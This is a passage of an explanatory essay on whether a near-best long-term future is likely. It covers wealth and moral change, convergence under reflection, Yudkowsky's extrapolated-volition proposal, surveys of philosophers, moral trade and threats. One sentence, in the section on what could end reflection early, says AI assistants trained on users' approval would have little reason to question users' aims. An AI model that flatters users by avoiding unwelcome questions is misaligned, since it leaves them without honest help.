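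These sums are small compared with the abundance that advanced AI might bring. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 adds about $6,000 a year to a Swede's income. The margin of error on the Swedish estimate for moral views runs from about −0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations per $100,000. If effects grow in proportion to the prize, winning $10 million could shift a person's views by anywhere from about −2 to 3 standard deviations, and a shift near either end would be enormous. The study therefore rules out large effects from ordinary prizes, but not from extreme wealth.

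The socialisation hypothesis also predicts this lack of effect on adults. Children would be a better test, but there is little evidence on them. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional cash payments to families made children from poorer homes more likely to vote as adults. Brännlund and colleagues found no such effect on the children of Swedish lottery winners. Neither result is strong evidence about values, since people with different values can be equally likely to vote.

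Finally, winners and recipients became richer while their society stayed the same. They still had the same neighbours, schools and newspapers, and Swedes already had a generous welfare state. If values depend on how secure everyone feels, giving money to a few people would produce little of the effect.

### Reflection, security or selection

Evidence that values change with wealth supports the hope that abundance will lead people to wiser preferences only if the change comes from something like reflection.

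Inglehart's theory doesn't require people to reflect on their values. Suppose a woman cares equally about having enough to eat and being free to speak her mind. She says that fighting rising prices matters most when food is scarce, but chooses freedom of speech when she has plenty. Her priorities have changed, but she may care about both as much as before. Inglehart thinks that almost everyone wants freedom, including people who give it low priority. If so, abundance reveals wants that people already had and does little to correct them.

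Inglehart found that inflation made every generation more materialist, and that they moved back when the economy recovered. Europeans born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the previous decade, which he attributes to stagnant real incomes for most people, high youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. If these changes came from moral reflection, they would probably not depend so closely on economic conditions. Attitudes to homosexuality may be a better example of reflection, because so many adults seem to have changed their minds, but people can also change their minds because their friends have.

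Forethought offers three other explanations for why moral views have become more liberal. The first is historical accident. If China had industrialised first, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, today's dominant values might be less individualistic or much more authoritarian. This explanation fits the growing differences between world regions, but it doesn't easily explain why richer countries tend to be more post-materialist.

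The second explanation is that economic conditions selected for liberal and egalitarian values. Societies with these values may have done better economically in the industrial and post-industrial age, perhaps because they made good use of educated workers and women's talents. Advanced AI could remove this advantage. If human labour no longer has any economic value, a government that silences or neglects its citizens might lose little by it, and economic conditions would no longer favour liberal values over others. Past trends would be a poor guide to what people would want in that world.

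The third is pressure to conform, which makes trade easier and war less likely. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that it should give up polygamy, which it had defended as a religious practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, no doubt sincerely, but their disapproval began in response to a threat rather than an argument.

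These explanations can all be partly true, and reflection may also have contributed. Duch and Taylor's finding about education is perhaps the most encouraging for someone who trusts reflection, because education exposes people to arguments and unfamiliar ways of life, though schools also teach the values of the society that runs them.

We also can't easily judge whether the changes were improvements. Forethought points out that our own values came from the same process, so we would probably approve of its results whatever they were.

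### Self-expression and concern for others

Even if the shift was an improvement, it was towards particular values. Inglehart found that "self-expression values", his name for a broader set that includes post-materialism, go with tolerance of foreigners and gay people, support for women's equality, and concern for the environment. People in countries that score highly on these values are more likely to have recycled something or signed a petition, but less likely to think that the government should make sure everyone is provided for, a view Inglehart classes with survival values.

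Apart from environmental protection, none of the items Inglehart lists concerns animal welfare or the interests of future generations. As rich societies became more tolerant, they also ate far more meat. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and Forethought reports that it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Forethought suggests that this is because much past progress came from people who spoke up for themselves. Slaves, workers, women and gay people could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. If moral progress depends on complaints from those who are badly treated, more wealth may do little for beings who can't complain.

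Population is a more disputed example. Families in rich countries are much smaller than they were two hundred years ago. Forethought estimates that if American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the smaller population may be one of the largest moral losses of the period, though it would be no loss if creating happy people is neutral. Either way, many people chose smaller families as they became richer and freer.

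Much of the tolerance that came with affluence is a willingness to let other people live as they like. That willingness gives people no particular reason to ask whether a galaxy is well used or whether a contented digital servant has been wronged, though an easygoing liberal would expect it to make a rich society go well.

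## Whether continued reflection leads people to the same values

A society could satisfy everyone's present preferences, leave the rest of its resources uncommitted, and let people go on learning and arguing for as long as they like. Poverty and manipulation may have distorted what people want today, and few people ask for anything on behalf of chickens or digital minds, but people who keep reflecting could notice and correct these mistakes. This is probably the strongest reply to the objections. It relies on the reflective standard, which counts people's later wants as well as their present ones.

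The best future is a narrow target, but people may still reach it if they aim for it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

Some moral disagreement also comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could lead them to agree. Advanced AI might supply that evidence and point out errors in people's reasoning. Forethought thinks each person could eventually run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years. It also cites Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are bad at it.

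### Two hopeful proposals

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He thinks that people mostly want to act on their better-informed preferences and dislike attempts to permanently fix hastily chosen values, and that their values will not diverge too much as they reflect. If humanity bargained successfully, he would expect the result to be worse by his own values than a world run on those values alone, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not 1,000.

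That view is hopeful about humanity, but it doesn't support expecting a near-best future. If a world run on Christiano's values is the best feasible one by his standards, a future ten times worse scores 0.1, far below the 0.5 that a mostly-great future needs. He also says his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

Christiano has another argument that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People who care about the distant future save more, so their share of the world's wealth grows. Suppose such people own 1% of all wealth and their fortunes grow by 5% a year, while everyone else's grow by 4%. After a thousand years, they would own more than 99%. But patience can serve almost any aim, including a purely selfish one. Forethought adds that if people make the most important decisions early, patient savers won't have time to catch up. In the example, they would own only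 about 2.6% after a hundred years.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these wishes agree. To show why granting requests isn't enough, he gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him.

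He didn't assume that they would agree. The AI was to leave options open where people's future choices were unpredictable, and to shut down safely if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. He first suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant descendants valued cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. Later in the essay, he moved this rule out of the core of the design, because a system that begins by requiring compromise may never escape it. He also left open whether different reasonable definitions of what people "would want" give the same result.

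### What the reply needs

Forethought asks whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and feel moved to act on it. For this to happen, people must reflect, their reflection must lead to accurate views, enough of them must agree, and they must act on the result. If each step had a 70% chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the chance that all four succeed would be about 24%.

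People also need to want to do whatever is best, even if that differs from what they now think is best. Alice may devote herself to helping the poor because she believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, philosophers say she wants the good *de dicto*. If she would carry on helping the poor regardless, she wants the good only *de re*. Forethought sees little sign that many people today want the good *de dicto*. It thinks most people like a number of things, including their own power, and simply want more of them.

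Today's broad agreement that health, wealth and freedom are valuable is weak evidence that reflection would lead people to the same values, because these things help on almost any view of a good life. Two people who list the improvements they want, starting with ending extreme poverty and easily curable diseases, may agree on many of them. Eventually their lists diverge, and the next improvement one person wants may rule out what the other considers the best future.

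### If there are moral truths

Forethought argues that the reply faces a problem whether or not moral realism is correct. If it is, people who reason well are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, because there is a moral truth for them to find. But that truth need not resemble what people already want, and Forethought expects that it would strike most people as weird or even alien.

People might avoid learning a moral truth, or learn it and not act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that a moral belief motivates by itself, so anyone who believes stealing is wrong is at least a little averse to stealing. If they are right, people who don't want to change may avoid learning the truth, much as we may avoid a lecture about how much we should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it. If they are right,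 a whole society might accept the truth without changing its behavior, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

Moral realism may not imply that the moral truth is alien to us. If there are any moral truths, one is that agony is bad, and nearly everyone already believes that. But the argument requires only that the truth about how to use most of the universe be alien, and nobody has much experience with that question.

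Meta-ethical hedonism holds that goodness is a property of experiences that we are directly aware of, so having a good experience inclines us to believe that it is good. If this is right, people who pursued pleasant lives for selfish reasons might end up valuing the right things without trying to. But only minds very different from ours may be able to have the best experiences. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Similarly, people might have to stop being themselves to have those experiences, and few would do that out of self-interest.

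### If there are no moral truths

If there are no moral truths of this kind, one outcome might be better than another, relative to you, simply because you prefer it. Society can't converge on everyone's preferences, because they conflict and because each of us cares much more about not starving than about strangers not starving. A more careful version of this view appeals to idealised preferences, so it matters whether different people's idealised preferences agree.

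People might reach the same values if there were one correct way to idealise a person's preferences. But anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has similar reasons to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. If people each reflect in the way they favour, they differ in their methods as well as their starting points. For example, when an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, some people might give up the intuition and others the theory.

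Small disagreements can matter a great deal. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Forethought compares expecting shared human preferences to settle these questions with expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Suppose there are ten such questions, and reflection brings 80% of people to the same answer on each. If their answers to different questions are unrelated, only 11% of people agree on all ten. If 95% agree on each question, 60% agree on all ten, but with thirty questions only 21% would agree on all of them. In practice, people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on the next, so more people would agree on every question than these figures suggest.

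This half of the argument also depends on a fussy view. Someone who, on reflection, wants a hundred billion free and happy people may lose little if others want something else, as long as there is room for both. MacAskill thinks he might be in this position. If different beings would not converge, he expects his own values on reflection to be closer to common sense, so much less would be at stake for him.

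Many people suspect that humans would agree with one another after reflection, while aliens and AI systems would not agree with us. Forethought finds this less plausible than either broad agreement among all these beings or almost no agreement. If only a narrow range of values would lead to a near-best future, shared human nature is too vague to guide people to those values. Something in the world itself would have to guide them, such as much stronger arguments for the true view, and that would also influence aliens. Christiano is more willing to rely on human nature. He is happier to accept values that come from being human than values that come from his particular childhood, so he would count a wider range of human futures as successes.

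These arguments, together with the possibility of trade between people who disagree, have led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. In an earlier book, he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. He then raised it to nearly 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5% to 10%.

### Small differences that grow

People may agree as much as they do only because they have reflected so little. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and walk in directions one degree apart are only 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres.

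Forethought suggests that reflection may be at least partly a random walk. As a toy model, suppose each person's views are a point that moves one unit in a random direction at every step. Two people who start together are typically √(2*n*) units apart after *n* steps, or about 14 units after a hundred steps and 1,400 after a million. If something also pulls both of them 1% of the way towards the same place before each random step, they typically stay within about 10 units of each other, however long they walk.

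After ten steps, the typical distance between people is 4.5 units without the pull and 4.3 with it, so nobody could tell from a short walk whether the pull exists. After a million steps, people without the pull would be about 140 times as far apart as people with it. The pull could come from moral truth, but it could also come from human psychology or pressure to conform, in which case people might all end up with the wrong values.

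Advanced technology could also make people change more at each step. Some people might remain human, others might enhance their bodies or become digital, and each might consult an AI adviser with different training and a different personality. People who were once very similar could end up with very little in common.

### Choosing which reflection to trust

Before people can follow their reflection, they have to decide which kind of reflection to trust. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), an essay that Forethought cites, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and all the information anyone could have. Its ideal world is full of complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain to him why this is good. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his idealized self says this would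 be a terrible mistake. It may understand something he can't, or its values may have gone wrong as it changed.

Full information does not guarantee that reflection leads people to the same values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and a discovery afterwards. The order in which someone encounters such influences may also change the values they end up with.

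A neutral way to choose a method of reflection is hard to find. People could rely on the methods they favour now, but those may be mistaken or conflict with one another. They could use the method they would favour after ideal reflection, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about fully informed selves arise here too.

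Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical version of himself has no automatic authority over him, and that people partly have to decide what to value. If he is right, people who reflect carefully could end up with different values without any of them making a mistake. He still expects some agreement among the people he might become, since hardly any of them would want to devote the world to eating bricks or torturing cats. Such agreement would help people avoid terrible futures but would do little to identify a near-best one.

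### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers have probably thought about these questions for longer than anyone else. PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical work, surveyed them in 2009 and 2020. The first survey had 3,226 respondents, including 1,803 philosophy faculty or people with doctorates. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the second, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table shows how many respondents in 2020 accepted or leaned towards each answer.

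| Question | Main answers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism correct? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Do moral judgements motivate by themselves? | Yes 41%, no 39% |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What is it ordinarily permissible to eat? | Meat 48%, animal products but not meat 26%, neither 18% |
| Would you enter a machine that gives you whatever experiences you want? | Yes 13%, no 77% |

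Most philosophers surveyed think that there are moral truths, but no account of what makes actions right has majority support, even though respondents could choose more than one. They are also almost evenly divided on whether moral beliefs motivate, and the conclusion of the realist half of Forethought's argument depends on the answer. They agree more on some questions, and 82% of those asked said that abortion in the first three months is permissible.

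The 2009 and 2020 surveys show little sign of rapid convergence. Support for moral realism among faculty rose from about 56% to 62%, but part of the rise may come from differences in method. The 2009 survey covered mainly leading departments in a few countries, and its main figures included people who skipped the question.

Philosophers may disagree more than other careful thinkers would, because a philosopher can make a career by attacking a popular view. But the philosophers in the 2020 survey may disagree less than humanity would, because they publish in English and share much of their training. The survey results are fairly good evidence that a few decades of careful thought do not bring people to the same values. They are much weaker evidence about people who could think for thousands of years, and far better than we can.

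### Experiments in deliberation

Shorter experiments with the public look more hopeful. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other policies. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt more warmly towards each other. Fishkin's team later found that participants voted differently from the control group about a year after the event.

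AI may also help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a system called the Habermas Machine to turn people's opinions into a statement their group would endorse, and to revise it in response to their criticisms. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together.

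These results are weak evidence that people would agree about the best use of galaxies. Participants discussed public policies, on which people may agree once they share the same facts. They also deliberated for about a long weekend. A million years is about 90 million times as long, so the experiments cover only the first step or two of the random walk.

The studies also measured agreement within groups rather than between them. People who talk to each other may settle on a compromise that another group, starting elsewhere, would never reach. A better test would have many groups from different societies deliberate separately for years and then compare their conclusions. The closest real example is discouraging, since the World Values Survey found that countries moved further apart on several moral questions as they grew richer.

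### What could end reflection early

Reflection also needs time, and an early decision could cut it short. If each century carried a 1% chance of lock-in, reflection would have a 90% chance of remaining open for a thousand years but only a 37% chance for ten thousand. A dictator might cause lock-in, and so might a majority that wrote its values into permanent law. Forethought expects that AI far more capable than humans could make contracts unbreakable, which would help people who don't trust each other to cooperate. Such contracts could also bind people long after they had changed their minds.

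Forethought worries that competition, rather than deliberate decisions, might determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Some false ideas might also spread because they are catchy, and a few might be so gripping that most people who considered them would adopt them and never reconsider.

Many people may not want to reflect. If you suspected that years of ethical reflection would convince you that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present this year. Forethought suspects that most people would find the idea of reflecting on what is best senseless, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or dislike the person they would become. Christiano thinks that people mostly endorse their better-informed preferences. Both views are impressions, and it matters a lot which is right.

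A wiser version of yourself might struggle to explain its conclusions to you. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you in an afternoon, unless you already want to defer to the person who has done the thinking.

People can also reflect at great length without questioning what matters most. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are right. Someone who cares only about wild nature could ask an AI how to protect it, but forbid the AI to question whether nature matters more than flourishing lives. AI assistants trained on users' approval would have little reason to raise the question.

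### Aiming for a society that can steer

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He argues that humanity can prepare for an excellent future without knowing what it looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still get a good education, and people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground to look around.

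MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. Earlier generations' utopias often look terrible to us, and ours would probably look terrible to our descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when advanced AI creates many huge problems at once, for example on whether to hurry towards cures and abundance or slow down to become wiser and safer.

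William MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia needs includes abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. One form of viatopia is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then work out what the best society would be.

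Viatopia resembles the reply in relying on abundance and open reflection. But a society could be on track for a near-best future while leaving many present wants unmet, and some would have to go unmet, such as a majority's wish to make its religion the law for ever. MacAskill also wants society to cultivate people's motivation to reflect, while the reply relies on people already having it. Cultivating that motivation would help with one of the conditions most likely to fail, but it would mean changing what people want, and someone would have to decide how.

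Viatopia is by definition on track for a near-best future, so we can't learn from the definition whether any real society would reach one. A society could have everything on MacAskill's list and still end up with people whose values differ too much for any one future to be near-best for them all. His list partly allows for this, since it includes gains from trade and fair ways of making decisions together.

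MacAskill also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, which is a mild form of lock-in. If the rules of public debate contain a mistake, such as having no one to speak for digital minds, that stability would preserve it. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty, and wanted his first design to be able to rewrite itself completely if people would want that. But a society that can change all its rules can also abolish the ones that keep reflection open.

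## Dividing resources among people who want different things

People may not need to agree on values for each to get a near-best future by their own standards. If most people's wants take few resources to meet, a minority with much larger aims could use the rest. Forethought imagines a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a small group holds the total view. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and the small group could fill every other reachable galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the small group loses almost nothing by giving up one, and the majority gives up galaxies it had little use for.

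This reply still depends on some people reaching the right values and acting on them, but they can be a minority. Forethought considers minorities as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

### Moral trade

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gave this kind of exchange its name. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities but eats meat, mostly for convenience. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

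Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give to Oxfam instead. If Rebecca thinks her side's campaigners are twice as effective as his, the two campaign donations together are worth as much to her as $500 for her own campaign. She should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

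A few people have tried this. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, and in exchange a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

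Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated helps with the first problem but not the second. Partly for this reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as ordinary trade has.

Forethought is more hopeful about the far future, because advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable and search for good deals for as long as necessary. Galaxies may also be easier to trade than changes in diet, because anyone could check who controls a galaxy and few owners would have given one up without a trade.

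### How much a small minority could get

*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two groups divide resources near Earth and distant ones. The first group values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and the second group does the reverse. If they split everything evenly, each gets 50.5 points, half of its 101-point maximum. If the first group takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100 points, or 99% of the maximum. Nash bargaining, a standard rule in economics, selects this division because it maximises the product of the two groups' gains over what they would have without a deal.

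A minority that starts with much less can still do well. Suppose the second group owns only 1% of each kind of resource, so it begins with 1% of its maximum. Under the same rule, it would sell its nearby resources and end up with 51% of the distant ones, just over half of its maximum. If the first group valued nearby resources a thousand times as much as distant ones, instead of a hundred times, the minority would get all the distant ones. So the less other people want the galaxies, the less power a minority needs to get them. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who buys most of the Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait because most of the owners would rather have the money.

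The minority needs something to sell. If the majority owned everything, it would have nothing to gain from trade, and the minority would depend on the majority's generosity.

### When people's wants fit together

Forethought lists several differences that make trade possible. Some people might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might care especially about our own solar system, while others might not care about location at all. People who want benefits soon could trade with people who don't mind waiting. People who dislike risk could sell their claims to distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

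People can also share the same resources if one use serves two views. Forethought calls such a use a hybrid good. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. A minority could also pay others to improve what they are doing, if the improvement costs little. For example, people who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well.

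*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing space into shells around the Earth. The innermost would be much like our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. In shells further out, people would live for centuries, and beyond those they would live in virtual worlds. The outermost shells would contain minds or structures that we might not recognise as valuable. People in the inner shells wouldn't know about the outer ones, so that ordinary life would keep its meaning. When they died, they could move outwards if, on reflection, they would want to. The post favours dividing space over dividing time, because otherwise people's descendants on Earth would one day have to hand the planet over.

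Its author gives this outcome a probability of about 5%, though they say they could easily change their mind. They get this figure by multiplying the chances that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that ordinary and large-scale values have similar influence (50%), that people with these values still want different resources (45%), and that the arrangement lasts (30%).

One commenter objects that the post starts from an appealing future and looks for arguments that it will happen. The author accepts this as fair criticism. The commenter also expects that a war over values would end with one side taking everything, and points out that some ideals are incompatible. For example, one person may see wild nature as a hell of suffering, while another would find an AI-managed world a kind of torture.

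The author replies that people this troubled by wild nature usually care about scale, so they would accept distant galaxies in exchange for leaving Earth alone. This works only if nobody wants to fill those galaxies with wild nature too. The author also concedes that some conflicts are about a particular place. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

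### When people want the same galaxies

Trade helps much less when people on both sides hold linear views. If two equally powerful groups want the same galaxies for different purposes, they can split them, and each gets 50% of what it wanted. A hybrid good improves on this only if each group values it more than half as much as its favorite use. With ten equal groups, a hybrid good worth 15% to each would beat a split, but every group would still be far from a near-best future.

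Forethought thinks a hybrid use of a galaxy is unlikely to do well on different linear views, because the best use on each view is probably very specific. Similar values may not help either. For example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other in a trade than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If the correct view is linear, then, its supporters' share of resources before any trade matters a great deal. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in *N* is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear wants of any kind. This implies that about a tenth of all people will have such wants.

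Suppose everyone has equal power, people with linear wants end up with nearly all the galaxies, and all the altruists hold the correct view. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, the future achieves about 1% of its possible value. A mostly-great future would need one person in 20 to be an altruist, and a near-best future about one in 11.

Even these figures may be too optimistic. Altruists disagree with one another, and Forethought thinks linear wants may become more common as people grow richer and reflect with the help of AI. If half of all people had linear wants, altruists who made up one person in 1,000 would get only 0.2% of the galaxies.

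### Threats

People can also bargain by threatening to make things worse. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, the world is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never been involved.

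Suppose people spend 1% of resources on carrying out threats and use the rest perfectly. If bads count as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. MacAskill tentatively puts the weight of bads at four to ten times that of goods, which gives a value between 0.95 and 0.89. At the top of his range, threats that use 1% of resources would prevent a near-best future.

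The table shows whether Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on different views.

| View | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and bads offset goods about equally | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and bads weigh heavily or count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling | Unlikely, unless people's aims fit together unusually well | Unlikely, unless people's aims fit together unusually well |

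The second row may be too hopeful about a world without threats. If bads count separately from goods, one star's worth of suffering can ruin an otherwise perfect future, and people might create that much suffering for their own purposes. Someone with this view couldn't safely let other groups do whatever they like in their own galaxies.

Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Laws against blackmail help today, but blackmail can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate request. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her.

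Ordinary moral trade can create a similar problem. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because people would stop offering to pay if their offers made things worse overall. But the target of a threat can't solve the problem this way, because they never made an offer. They would have to convince the other side that they will never pay.

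### Who bargains, and when

Trade can't help the correct view if nobody with power holds it. If one person in 1,000 holds it, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. But rulers are not chosen at random, and people who seek power may be less likely than others to hold the correct view.

If power is shared widely, a different danger is that a majority may ban things it doesn't care about. Forethought's example is that most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value but a minority values highly, and which are arguably not very harmful to society. A majority that was content with the Milky Way could similarly forbid anyone to settle other galaxies, and its members would still have almost everything they want.

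The timing of a bargain also matters. Many people today would gladly give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for good health and a comfortable home. Once they have those things, they may value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If two equally powerful groups both value galaxies this way and have nothing else to trade, Nash bargaining splits the galaxies in half. People also don't yet know what they would want after long reflection. Forethought thinks they might therefore agree now to follow some widely accepted method of reflection, but refuse once they knew where it led.

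Early bargains therefore look better for a minority with large aims, but they may be unfair to poor people, whose wants may have adapted to having little. An unbreakable contract would hold them to a bargain based on those wants even after their lives improved. One remedy would be to let people sell most, but not all, of their claim. There are so many stars within reach that even a small reserve would leave people plenty if their wants grew.

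### MacAskill's estimates

The arguments about reflection and trade led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value from under 1% of what it might be to nearly 10%. Studying them in more depth led him to lower it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

Forethought doesn't say how much each argument contributed to these changes. It considers trade among people who partly disagree more realistic than general agreement, so trade may account for much of the increase. It emphasises concentrated power, poor methods of collective decision-making and threats as obstacles, which may help explain why the estimate fell again.

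An expected value of 10% could mean that the future will probably achieve a tenth of its potential, or that it has a one in ten chance of being close to the best because trade works and a nine in ten chance of achieving very little. In either case, small increases in expected value matter a lot. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, raising the expected value of the future given survival from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing the risk of extinction entirely, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.
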